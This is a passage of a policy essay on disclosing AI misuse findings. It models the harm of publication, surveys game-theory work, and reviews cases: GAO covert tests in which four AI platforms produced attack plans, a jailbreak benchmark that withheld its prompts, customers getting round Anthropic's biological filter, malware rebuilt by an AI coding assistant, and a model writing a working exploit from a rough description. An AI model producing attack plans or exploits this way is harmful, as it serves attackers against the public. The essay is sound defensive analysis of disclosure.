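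The advice in Anthropic's November 2025 report is weaker. It suggests that security teams experiment with AI, but a team couldn't tell when it had done enough. Teams without access to the private indicators also couldn't check whether the same group had already broken into their systems.

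## Estimating whether publication raises or lowers expected harm

A warning about cloned voices might lead some banks to change their identity checks and some fraudsters to try voice cloning. To compare these effects, a publisher has to measure both in the same units. A simple model can do this, although its inputs are mostly guesses.

### A model of attempts, defences and delay

Suppose gangs attempt voice-cloning fraud at a steady rate and every success does the same harm. Let one unit be the harm done in a month at the current rate. If nobody publishes anything and no bank changes its checks, the fraud does T units of harm in T months.

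Publication changes this in two ways. It immediately raises the number of attempts by a share *a*. After a lag of *L* months, defenders finish the changes they made because of the warning, and these cut the chance that an attempt succeeds by a share *d*. The harm over the whole period is then:

(1 + a) × [L + (T − L) × (1 − d)]

The square brackets cover the L months when attempts succeed as often as before, followed by the months when fewer succeed. The factor (1 + a) adds the extra attempts, which continue through both periods.

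If defenders could act at once, publication would lower expected harm only if d, the proportional cut in attackers' success rate, were greater than a / (1 + a), where a is the proportional rise in attempts. The success rate would have to fall by more than 20% if attempts rose by 25%, and by more than 50% if attempts doubled.

A lag between publication and the drop in attackers' success makes the test harder to pass. For example, publication might raise attempts by 25% immediately but cut their success rate by 40% only after the lag. If one unit is the harm expected in a month without publication, the total over two years without publication is 24 units. With a 6-month lag, publication reduces the total to 1.25 × (6 + 18 × 0.6) = 21 units, a fall of 12.5%. With an 18-month lag, publication increases it to 27 units, a rise of 12.5%. The two effects cancel when the lag is 12 months.

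These inputs are invented. The measured increases in attacks on software can't replace the guess for *a*, because they followed the disclosure of flaws and exploit code, not summaries or rankings of AI misuse.

### Changing the inputs

The table gives the longest lag, in months, at which publication would not raise total harm over two years.

| Rise in attempts | Success falls by 20% | Success falls by 40% | Success falls by 80% |
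|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 18.5 | 21 |
| 25% | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| 50% | Always raises harm | 4 | 14 |
| 100% | Always raises harm | Always raises harm | 9 |

A publisher rarely knows the lag exactly but may be confident that it is less than a year. That confidence would be enough to justify publishing if attempts rose by 25% and the success rate fell by 40%, but not if attempts rose by 50% with the same fall in the success rate.

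The length of the period over which harm is counted matters as much as the lag. With a lag of 18 months, publication raises harm over two years, leaves it unchanged over three and lowers it by 10% over five. The Justice Department's argument about chemical plants, that attackers would benefit at once and residents only later, is therefore strongest over a short period. But the period shouldn't run past the date when the route would have stopped being useful to attackers anyway, for instance because banks had stopped using voice checks.

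The model also gives every attempt the same chance of success, although newcomers attracted by a warning probably succeed less often than experienced gangs. If they succeed half as often, a 25% rise in attempts adds only 12.5% to the harm. The total in the 18-month case then drops from 27 units to 24.3, which is close to breaking even.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from software security, including that attackers would build their own version anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether those arguments apply to AI research. They listed the facts that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more, and most of these correspond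 to an input in the model.

| Question | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Would attackers discover this themselves or learn it from each other? | If so, *a* is smaller |
| Can attackers understand it and use it without much else? | If so, *a* is larger |
| Would defenders have found it anyway? | If so, publication deserves less credit for *d* |
| Does an effective fix exist? | If not, *d* is close to zero |
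| How many people have to adopt the fix, and at what cost? | The more people and the higher the cost, the longer *L* and the smaller *d* |

The attackers who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends this zone to less skilled people. An AI model that supplies the expertise a user lacks could do the same, even if the publication contained no code.

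Independent discovery can reverse the model's result. Suppose gangs would have worked out the voice-cloning method by themselves after 6 months, and attempts would then have risen by the same 25%. Harm without publication would be 6 + 18 × 1.25, or 28.5 units. Publication with an 18-month lag still leads to 27 units, so it now lowers harm by about 5% instead of raising it.

Discovery by defenders has the opposite effect. If banks would have noticed and fixed the weakness by month 15 without publication, the harm would be 15 + 9 × 0.6, or 20.4 units, slightly less than the 21 units from publishing with a 6-month lag. A private notice before publication would likewise lower the figure against which publication is compared.

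Researchers sometimes argue that holding back a finding achieves nothing because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten groups might each publish because they expect the other nine to. This is good advice for a field whose members might agree to hold back, but it is less persuasive if a rival would ignore any agreement, because holding back would then delay attackers only until the rival published.

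### How much attackers already know

Political scientists Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel analyzed a similar trade-off for governments in *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010). In the simplest case, with one target, releasing information makes terrorists more likely to know about the target but can also help defenders protect it.

Their case shows where a figure like 25% might come from. If officials think there is an 80% chance that attackers already know about a weakness, publication can raise that to 100% at most. This is a relative increase of 25%, so cutting attackers' chance of success by just over 20% would outweigh it. If the chance that attackers know is only 20%, publication could multiply it by five, and defences would have to cut the chance of success by more than 80% to outweigh that.

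Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging what attackers know by asking whether a casual observer could see the weakness and whether an internet search would find it. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals through Washington. But if airport swabs missed a class of explosive, attackers would need to do substantial research to find out, so the authorities should keep quiet.

This test works for separate facts but can miss an attention hazard. Zawahiri could have found his books on biological weapons years earlier, but by his own account he paid attention only after his enemies voiced their fears. Shapiro and Siegel make a related mistake when they argue that hiding chemical plants' accident scenarios may achieve little because terrorists can read the hazard labels on trucks entering a plant. An attacker who reads labels learns about one plant, but the database of scenarios would have let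 him compare 15,000.

Shapiro and Siegel also examine general data that could help either attackers or defenders find unknown weaknesses. Publishing such data speeds up both sides' searches, and it tends to reduce harm if defenders find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers find them. Shapiro and Siegel think defenders are usually faster in the case of terrorism, because a small cell can't match a country's universities and companies. That assumption is less safe for fraud and hacking, where criminals are numerous, often well funded and able to use AI in their own search.

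### Testing the comparison with software on two AI routes

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the software industry's practice of publishing flaws may not suit AI. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. AI misuse more often exploits social habits, which are harder to change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

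A jailbreak for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers is a fixable route, because the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. Suppose it does so within half a month and cuts the jailbreak's success rate by 80%. Even if publication doubled the number of attempts, harm over two years would fall from 24 units to 10.4. The software practice transfers well to this route, but badly if the same jailbreak works on open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies people have already downloaded.

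AI voice imitation, an example Shevlane and Dafoe use, is a hard route to fix. In a case reported in 2019, criminals telephoned a company and used AI to imitate its chief executive's voice. People rely on familiar voices to identify each other, and they would lose something useful if they stopped. A firm can require staff to call back before making a payment, but millions of firms would have to adopt the rule, and staff would have to follow it even when the boss sounded impatient. Software that detects cloned voices might require firms to monitor calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices.

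Suppose a public warning cut the success rate of fake-executive calls by 10%, but only after a year. Over two years, publication would raise harm if it increased attempts by more than about 5%. Such a small increase would be enough to outweigh the benefit, which supports Shevlane and Dafoe's caution. But by now criminals would learn almost nothing new from a general warning about cloned executives, so the increase could easily be smaller than 5%. Their argument applies best to findings that are both hard for defenders to act on and new to attackers, such as which kinds of company most readily pay out after a fake call.

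They also make software look easier to repair than it is. Edwards's scans showed that many organisations leave flaws open for months even when attackers are known to be using them. Other fields also have weaknesses that are hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The researcher admitted that only replacing the master-key system would fully solve the problem, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Whether defenders can fix a weakness is therefore a better guide to the effect of publishing it than whether it involves AI.

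### Attackers who switch between routes

The calculations so far count only the harm from one route. Some gangs that take up voice cloning after a warning would otherwise have committed another kind of fraud, so the harm that fraud would have caused has to be subtracted from the total.

In the 18-month case, suppose 60% of the extra attempts come from gangs that gave up forging cheques. If each cheque attempt did as much harm as a voice-cloning attempt does now, harm from cheque fraud would fall by 3.6 units over two years. This would reduce total harm from 27 to 23.4, slightly less than the 24 expected without publication. If a cheque attempt did half as much harm, the total would be 25.2, and publication would still raise harm by 5%.

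Attackers can also switch to another route when one becomes harder. In the 6-month case, publication cut harm from 24 units to 21. That gain would disappear if a third of the gangs responded to the new checks by switching to another fraud that was as harmful as voice cloning had been, though a bank that counted only voice fraud would still record a drop in harm.

An American programme screened shipping containers at foreign ports that handled 80% of the containers bound for the United States. Vicki Bier, who studies how to defend targets against terrorists, pointed out in *Choosing What to Protect* (2005) that this might achieve nothing if attackers could use the ports that handled the other 20%.

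Switching between banks within a route is just as important. The 40% cut in success could come from half the banks adopting a callback that stops 80% of attempts against them. That assumes gangs keep choosing banks at random. If they can easily find out which banks still rely on the voice check, they will all go to those banks and succeed as often as before. *d* would then be zero, and publication would raise harm by the full 25%. This is a good reason to doubt any estimate of *d* based only on the banks that acted.

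Some defensive measures leave attackers with fewer alternatives. If all banks made it harder to open accounts for receiving stolen money, several kinds of fraud would become more expensive at once. Bier recommends this approach when there are too many targets to protect one by one.

Defending against one route can also affect defences against others. Shapiro and Siegel note that information which makes one defence cheaper frees money for others. For example, sharing a pathogen's genetic data might speed up a vaccine and reduce the need to stockpile drugs. A warning may also lead a busy security team to postpone other repairs, and the total should include any harm from the delay.

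### Announcing defences to an attacker who is watching

Economists and engineers have used game theory to study attackers who choose a target after seeing how well each one is defended. In Bier's model, the attacker multiplies what a target is worth to him by his chance of success and picks the target with the higher result. The defender must decide how to protect the targets without knowing exactly how much the attacker values each one.

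Bier concludes that the defender should generally announce its defences. A defender that acts openly can always make the same choices it would have made in secret, so it does at least as well, and it may do better by steering the attacker towards less damaging targets. If attacking also uses up the attacker's resources, good defences can deter an attack altogether. In *Choosing What to Protect*, the published version of the model, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) found that a defender may even prefer not to strengthen a target further when doing so would take no resources, because strengthening it would send the attacker to a more damaging target.

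An example with two banks shows when an announcement deters attackers and when it redirects them to another target. Suppose a successful fraud earns a gang $100,000 at either bank and each attempt costs $20,000, so the gang attacks only if it expects to succeed more than 20% of the time. With no information, it guesses that its chance of success is 30% at North Bank and 25% at South Bank. In fact, North has strong checks, and only 10% of attempts there would succeed. South's checks may be equally strong, or so weak that 60% would succeed.

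| What the banks' regulator publishes | Gang's estimates for North and South | Gang's choice | Expected loss to the banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% and 25% | North | $10,000 |
| North is strong | 10% and 25% | South | $10,000 if South is strong, $60,000 if it is weak |
| Both are strong | 10% and 10% | Neither | Nothing |
| North is strong and South is weak | 10% and 60% | South | $60,000 |

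If both banks are strong, publishing that fact stops the attack. But if South is weak, publishing nothing keeps the gang at North, where it will probably fail. Publishing South's weakness sends the gang to South and raises the expected loss sixfold, unless South can improve its checks before the gang calls. Announcing only that North is strong does the same damage, because it also sends the gang to South.

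The announcement deters the gang only because failed attempts cost it money. Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, show that a defender should reveal nothing in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The attacker can always ignore a message, so a message can't leave him worse off. But the bank and the gang would both prefer that the gang not spend $20,000 on a hopeless attempt, so a truthful announcement can help them both.

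Bier's argument for openness applies when the defender has allocated defences sensibly. She adds that a defender who has protected the wrong targets might prefer to keep that secret. Red-team summaries often report that kind of failure, which limits how far the games support publishing misuse forecasts.

Secrecy can also be better when a defence covers only some targets. Bier's example is armed air marshals, who travel on only some flights. Passengers may know that the marshals exist, but the authorities keep secret which flights they are on. Similarly, a bank whose investigators can review only one suspicious call in ten could announce the reviews without revealing how it picks the calls.

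### What attackers infer from spending and silence

Even without an announcement, an attacker may learn about a weakness by watching where defenders spend money. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analysed a defender who knows how weak a site is when the attacker doesn't. Spending more on a very weak site reduces the loss if someone attacks it, but may also reveal the weakness and invite an attack.

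Powell found that whether secrecy or protecting weaker sites matters more depends on how much the next dollar would improve a site's protection. If weaker sites are at least as hard to improve as stronger ones, secrecy generally matters more. The defender then spends the same way however weak the site is, so the attacker learns nothing from the spending. If weaker sites are easier to improve, protecting them may matter more.

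A small bank with no second check probably belongs in the second group, because callbacks cost little and remove most of the weakness. The bank should add them even if hiring staff to make the calls reveals the weakness. An old refinery may belong in the first group, since a few extra guards could draw attention to the danger without reducing it much. Powell studied spending. Publishing a warning involves the same choice, except that attackers don't have to infer the weakness.

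Silence can be informative too. If every strong bank advertises its checks, a gang will suspect the banks that don't.

In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) simulated two encounters between an attacker and a defender. In one version, the defender's security is either ordinary or strong, and only the defender knows which. The defender can tell the truth about its spending, lie or say nothing. Honesty costs the defender the least and lying costs the most.

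In the model, secrecy mattered only when the cost of attacking was intermediate, because the attacker always struck when attacks were cheap and never did when they were expensive enough. At one such cost, a strong defender paid to keep its spending secret and an ordinary one didn't, so the attacker took secrecy as a sign of strength and left the strong defender alone in the second round. At a higher cost, the ordinary defender also kept its spending secret a third of the time, so the attacker could no longer be sure that a secretive defender was strong.

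Zhuang and colleagues chose these costs for illustration, so the simulations can't show how often real defenders gain from secrecy. They do suggest that a publisher can't assume attackers will read silence as weakness or as strength, because that depends on what other defenders usually disclose.

### When the publisher's own interest differs

In Bier's model, separate defenders tend to spend too much on security, partly because each gains by pushing attackers onto the others. Likewise, North Bank would benefit from advertising its strong checks even if the gang then stole far more from South Bank. A regulator responsible for both banks would have reason to stop the advertising.

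Officials may instead lean against publishing. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, a few of them from private companies. More than half thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it, and 40% gave the possibility of backlash a lot of weight. Such an official could reasonably expect to be blamed for one visible attack but get no credit if publication prevented a hundred frauds.

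A security firm that wins customers through publicity has the opposite bias. Either kind of publisher could write down its estimates of *a*, *d* and *L* before deciding and ask someone with no stake to challenge them. The reviewer should look hardest at *a* when an official wants to withhold and at *L* when a firm wants to publish, because firms that sell security have an incentive to expect quick action.

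## Deciding how much detail to publish

A publisher who decides to warn people about cloned voices must also choose how much detail to give. The publisher could report the same test calls to banks as one sentence about a trend or as a list of the banks that failed. Extra detail usually helps both attackers and defenders, but rarely by the same amount.

### The voice-cloning finding at four levels

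Suppose the security firm made its 50 calls to ten banks, five to each. It could describe the results at any of these levels of detail.

| Level | What the firm publishes | What an attacker gains | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trend | "Cloned voices pass telephone identity checks more often than they used to." | Almost nothing, since the news has covered it | A reason for banks and regulators to look into the problem |
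| Weak type of defence | "A bank that accepts a matching voice without a second check is exposed." | A sign of what to look for when choosing a bank | The repair, which is to add a second check |
| Detection rates by sector | "Large banks detected 70% of cloned voices and small banks 20%." | A group of banks to call first, and an estimate of the profit | A budget argument for small banks and a priority for their regulator |
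| Named firm | "This bank detected none of our five calls." | A target | Pressure on the bank and a warning to its customers |

The sector rates come from these results, which are as imaginary as the firm.

| Kind of bank | Banks tested | Calls | Cloned voices detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Small | 5 | 25 | 5 (20%) |
| Private | 1 | 5 | 1 (20%) |

A gang that picked one of the ten banks at random would get through on 60% of its calls. If it read the sector rates and called only small banks, it would get through on 80%, a third more successes from the same number of calls. Naming the banks could raise the rate further, because if three of the small banks missed every cloned voice, the gang would call only those three and get through every time.

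The bank's fix is the same at every level of detail below the first. A manager who learns that a matching voice is no longer enough to verify a caller can add a callback without knowing how other banks did. She already knows whether her bank makes a second check, whereas a gang has to call to find out. This is the best argument for describing a weakness by the type of defence instead of by who has it, since a bank's staff can tell from the description whether their bank is exposed, but an outsider can't tell which banks are.

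The argument is weaker if outsiders can easily test a defence. A gang might need only one short call to learn how a bank verifies customers, in which case leaving out the sector rates does little to protect small banks. The argument also fails if the people who need to act are outsiders too. A customer can't see the bank's procedures any better than the gang can, although he can ask about them.

For this finding, the firm could reasonably publish which type of defence is weak and the overall result, 30 passes in 50 calls. A manager can use the overall figure to support a request for money, and it doesn't single out small banks. The firm can give the sector rates to the regulator. If small banks still do nothing, publishing their rate may be the only way to put pressure on them, and the firm could then accept the extra risk.

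Naming banks on this evidence would also be unfair. A bank that stops half of all cloned voices would still miss at least four out of five by chance about 19% of the time. The firm would need to make many more calls to each bank to tell weak defenses from bad luck.

### Categories that identify their members

The table's row for private banks covers only one bank. If no other private bank in the country checks customers by voice, anyone who knows the market can identify it and will know that the sector's rate is that bank's own. The security firm could merge the row with the small banks and report that the six banks together detected 6 of 30 calls.

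A category of two banks has a similar problem, because each bank can subtract its own result from the total to get the other's. A gang that has already tried one of the banks can do the same. Requiring at least three banks per category prevents this, unless someone knows the results for all but one.

Even in a large category, a published total reveals each member's result if all the results are the same. If all five small banks had missed every call, a reader could have applied the finding to each of them by name. A publisher therefore has to check the results as well as the size of the group before deciding that a total conceals individual results.

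Even without numbers, a description can be so specific that few organisations fit it. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic left most victims of hacking unnamed, but described one as a North African government technology authority from which attackers took more than 300,000 national identity records. North Africa has only a few countries, so very few organisations could match. Calling the victim "a government agency" would have concealed its identity much better, and most readers would have lost nothing useful.

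### The lettered platforms in the GAO tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran into the problem of identical results. In spring 2026 its investigators secretly tested the four most used AI platforms. *Artificial Intelligence Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) names all four (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) but reports their results under randomly assigned letters, A to D. The investigators also randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, mass casualties or economic harm.

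All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Readers therefore know that each named platform did this, and the letters hide only which platform produced which plan. If only one had produced a plan, the letters would have hidden which one, and a reader would have had a one-in-four chance of guessing it.

Using letters in place of the platforms' names probably does little to hinder an attacker, who can still read that any of the four might help him. It does more to prevent unfair comparisons. GAO ran a single test on each platform, and platforms in different scenarios faced different tasks, so readers who knew the names might rank the companies on inadequate evidence. Even with the names withheld, Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in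 test* (2026).

The redactions matter far more to public safety. Kevin Walsh of GAO said the agency left out the prompts and the specific "recipes" for safety reasons. GAO printed a modified image, a simulated map and a re-created timeline with parts blacked out. Its table records whether each platform suggested a place and a time, but doesn't give the address or the date. This shows legislators how complete the plans were without giving attackers a plan to follow.

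GAO did publish one point that might interest an unskilled attacker. The information GAO obtained wasn't new, but the platforms had assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Someone who had put off an attack because the research seemed too hard might reconsider. But this was also most of what Congress needed to know. Without it, the finding would have been that chatbots can repeat public information, which would have given Congress little reason to legislate.

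Each plan took less than 12 hours, though GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the work, left out that caution when she said that a terrorist could log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". GAO could decide what to redact, but it had no control over her summary, which far more people will read. When deciding how much detail to include, a publisher should probably assume that the most alarming sentence will be quoted without its context.

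The companies needed more detail than the public did. Walsh described a discussion with one of them about more than 300 prompts that GAO had submitted. The company's staff said that about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. This breakdown would have helped readers of the public version judge how hard the testers had to work, and it contains nothing an attacker could copy. It might discourage some potential attackers, though others would conclude that persistence works.

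Researchers can also report a count instead of letters. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) named ten AI search services in a table of how often each cites its sources. They then paid a commercial firm to post material about an invented concept online, and reported that 8 of the 10 services cited it within seven days. A reader can infer that any given service on the list has an 80% chance of being one of the eight, which is nearly as useful as the names to someone hoping to plant false information. The researchers also published what they paid the firm, and a manipulator would probably find that more useful than knowing which two services had not cited the material.

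### Anthropic's cyber and biological cases

Anthropic's report is useful for comparing levels of detail because a single publisher chose different levels for different harms. It covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, scams, and the unauthorised copying of AI models' abilities. The PDF has 37 pages on hacking and ten on biological misuse.

| | Hacking cases | Biological cases |
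|---|---|---|
| People | Online aliases, languages and sometimes more | Withheld |
| Places | Often the attackers' country, once their city | Withheld |
| Methods | Names of malware and outlines of how attackers automated their work | General aims of the research, with specific techniques withheld |
| What was attacked or studied | Mostly kinds of organisation | A virus or group of viruses in three of the five cases |
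| Traces defenders can search for | Internet addresses and other indicators | None |

Much of the difference between cyber and biological forecasts comes from what defenders can do with the details. A security team can search its records for an indicator the same afternoon it is published. Hospitals and health agencies have nothing similar to search, so the names of laboratories or techniques would give them little to act on. Developing a defence against a new pathogen would also take far longer than blocking an internet address.

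Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving out the scientists' identities. They are working researchers whom it does not accuse of intending harm, and naming them or their laboratories could endanger them. It was less protective of suspected hackers. It identified two members of one group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, and gave their field of study, the company where one of them had interned and the company where he was seeking a job. His classmates could quite possibly recognise him from these details, while few defenders outside those two companies could use his employment history.

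The outlines of automated hacking are harder to judge. One describes how a group used AI, stage by stage, to search for unknown flaws in network equipment, and another group could use it as a template. Anthropic observed that anyone can already download tools that do much of the same work, which reduces the harm of publishing it. Equipment makers could also act on the outline by running the same kind of search on their own products before attackers do.

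Anthropic was not entirely consistent about biology. It said it was withholding "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved", but named a virus or group of viruses in three of the five cases. Knowing the subject helps a specialist judge how worrying the research was. In one of these three cases, however, Anthropic also explained why a deliberate release would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak, which gives a reader a reason to prefer that virus to others. The case was about customers getting round Anthropic's controls and did not need this explanation.

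The biological section also reveals a weakness in Anthropic's automated filter by explaining in broad terms which kind of research the filter aims to stop and which kind it deliberately lets through. A malicious scientist could learn from this that he has less to hide, but he could learn the same thing by typing in a request, so publishing it saves him little effort. Other AI companies may have filters with the same gap, and neither they nor governments can easily discover it from outside. Anthropic used the example to argue that AI companies should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users, and readers could hardly assess that argument without knowing about the gap.

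When Anthropic reported on a network of deceptive dating apps, it divided the information according to who could use it. It published the domain names, an internet address and the apps' identifiers, which any security team can block. It gave Apple and Google the identities behind the store listings, because only those companies could remove the listings. The public version still outlines how the apps got past the stores' reviewers. Most readers would have needed only a short statement that the apps had done so, since Apple and Google had the full account.

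### Rankings of AI tools, epidemics and crimes

A ranking is harder to redact, because the order is the finding. One solution is to publish how many items are in the top category without naming them. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this for AI tools that design or analyse biological material. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they assessed 57 advanced tools and rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, notes that the two organisations did not disclose which tools they had assessed.

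The index scores each tool on how far its abilities could serve misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. Someone looking for a tool to misuse would want to know the same three things. A list of the 13 tools of concern would therefore give them what they were looking for, whereas from the total they would learn only that about 23% of an undisclosed set of tools are of concern.

Leaving out the names makes it harder to regulate the tools and add safeguards. Manlangit and colleagues, who wanted to work out which national rules apply to such tools, mention the missing names as a limitation of the index. A university can't check whether its staff have built a Red tool, and a funder can't make safeguards a condition of its next grant. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, stresses that the same tools could speed up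 the discovery of drugs and vaccines. Their developers are thus mostly legitimate scientists, who might add safeguards if someone told them their own tool's rating without naming the other 12.

An intermediate option is to publish ratings by function, such as the number of Red tools that predict how a protein folds. Policymakers could then see which kinds of tool need rules. But research fields are small, and if only one leading tool performs a function, readers can identify it from the category.

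Forecasts of broad outcomes avoid most of this problem. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters on AI and biological risk. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, then fell to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

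These headline figures are no more specific than a general trend, yet they are much more useful than the corresponding sentence about cloned voices. A legislator can see how much the experts expected two particular policies to reduce the risk, but an attacker can't learn which pathogen to choose or how to obtain it. He might infer that screening is an obstacle, but governments have debated screening publicly for years. The figures can help legislators without naming a pathogen because the policies are the same whichever one an attacker might use. A hospital deciding which vaccine to stock would learn very little from them.

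The 2020 crime ranking from University College London covered more of what a criminal considers when choosing a crime, because its experts also assessed how hard each crime would be to stop. That was reasonable, since police need to know where existing defences won't work. It also matters whether scores on the ranking's four criteria appear separately or only as a total, as this invented example with marks out of ten shows.

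| | Harm | Profit | Ease | Difficulty of stopping it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| Crime B | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 21 |

A criminal who wants money will ignore the harm column if he can see the separate scores, and choose B, which beats A by 18 to 13 on the rest. If he sees only the totals, he may choose A, earning less but doing three times as much harm. The total is also a poor guide for a bank's fraud team, which would want to know about B. Publishing only a total makes sense when the intended reader cares about the same mixture of things as the total measures, as a government setting national priorities might.

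### Release rules for the MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues set out their rules more explicitly than most publishers. They withheld the exact attack prompts for their jailbreak benchmark, along with the reusable templates, the procedures for turning an ordinary prompt into an attack, the code and the detailed settings. The list is useful because it also covers the means of producing new attacks. If a publisher removed the prompts but left in the template, readers could still use it to write new ones.

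The researchers also kept the specific attacks secret, both to protect the public and to keep the benchmark's future results reliable. Developers who knew exactly what the test contained could train their models to pass it without making them any safer against other attacks. But secrecy means outsiders have to trust the researchers' choice of attacks, which largely determines how weak a system looks.

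Maple and colleagues consulted industry partners and others before deciding what to release. Companies that build AI systems are well placed to spot a dangerous detail, but they also benefit if embarrassing results stay vague. A publisher could guard against this by asking anyone who wants a passage removed to explain how an attacker would use it.

### Pressure on AI companies to publish more

Some publishers are removing detail, but reviewers of AI companies' safety policies are asking for more. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for each company to define the greatest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. All 12 companies assessed scored below 25% on this. Many had used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

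The reviewers make a strong case. A company that never states a limit still sets one through the safeguards it does or doesn't build, but outsiders can't see that limit to question it. A written figure also makes it obvious if the company later relaxes its standards. The law has begun to rely on these policies too. California requires large developers to publish theirs, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give theirs to the EU's AI Office.

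Publishing a limit on total risk would help attackers very little. Suppose a company promised to keep the annual chance that its models contribute to an attack killing 1,000 people below one in 10,000. A terrorist could read that promise without learning anything about which attack would work.

The reviewers also want companies to turn the limit into measurable thresholds. A company that finds its model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability would have to show that its safeguards are effective enough to match, for instance by stopping 95% of attempts at misuse. This demand for accountability comes closer to helping attackers because, although publishing the requirement is fairly safe, publishing the company's measurements for each misuse route could show an attacker which one to use.

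Suppose the company's target is to stop 95% of attempts, and its safeguards stop 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 70% across five types of attack. Publishing the full list would show attackers which type works best. Publishing only the average, 92%, would hide this but make the safeguards look only slightly below target. If the company publishes the lowest figure without naming the type, readers can see the 25-point shortfall, and attackers still have to find the weak spot. An attacker trying the five types in random order would reach the weak one third, on average, so withholding the name gives only modest protection unless each attempt takes a lot of time or money, or the company has tested many more types.

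## Testing whether readers can work out what was left out

Leaving a detail out of a forecast protects people only if attackers can't easily work it out from the rest. An attacker who knows roughly what kind of weakness to look for can try the likely places one by one, so the protection depends on how many there are and how long each takes to check.

Suppose a weakness could be in any of 200 places, and a published hint narrows these to five. An attacker who tries them in random order needs about 100 checks on average without the hint and three with it.

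| Time for each check | Average search without the hint | Average search with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One day | 100 days | 3 days |

A hint saves readers more than three months if checks are slow, but less than two hours if checks are quick, since secrecy was delaying them very little anyway. A publisher therefore has to be most careful about hints in the cases where secrecy works best. AI models change the calculation because they can suggest better places to look and can also do the checking.

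### Rebuilding malware from a published analysis

Trend Micro's 2025 attempt to recreate an espionage toolkit from its own published analysis gives some idea of what a model can rebuild from a report. Flores and colleagues used an AI coding assistant, which planned the work and then wrote code that imitated how the toolkit contacted its operators and kept itself running on a victim's computer. They later had it rewrite the program in another language. Safeguards were a minor obstacle because models without them are easy to obtain.

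Flores and colleagues don't estimate how long a skilled person would have needed to turn the code into a working tool. It would probably take less time now than in 2025, because models have become much better at writing and testing software.

The team found that more detailed reports lead to more accurate code. The assistant reused what Trend Micro had published and didn't recover what the company had left out, which is mildly reassuring about omissions. But the team didn't test what a skilled person could produce with the same assistant and no report. The result might have been just as dangerous, in which case the report did little more than make the code resemble one particular group's.

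Flores and colleagues favour publishing because detailed reports let defenders prepare for known methods, improve detection software and help the teams that respond to break-ins. They judge that these benefits significantly outweigh the risk, but they did not measure either the benefits or the risk. They also describe such reports as a by-product of Trend Micro's work on the security products it sells, so the company gains from publishing whether or not their judgement is right.

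### Finding a flaw from a rough description

Willison (2026), a link post by the programmer Simon Willison, relays a more worrying case from August 2026. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, wrote a fix for a flaw in a related piece of web software and put it online for discussion. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests of the kind an attacker would send to test for the flaw. Projects like his normally take a few days to discuss a fix and a week or two to release it.

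Madhavapeddy then tried to find the flaw with his own AI agents. He concluded that they could find it "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). According to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a working attack in under a minute.

The two parts of his account support different conclusions. The strangers who probed his website could read the proposed fix, which told them much more than a vague hint would. Attackers have long studied fixes to find the flaws behind them, though not this quickly. Only his own experiment tested a rough description, and he wrote that description already knowing the flaw, so he could tell at once when an agent had found it.

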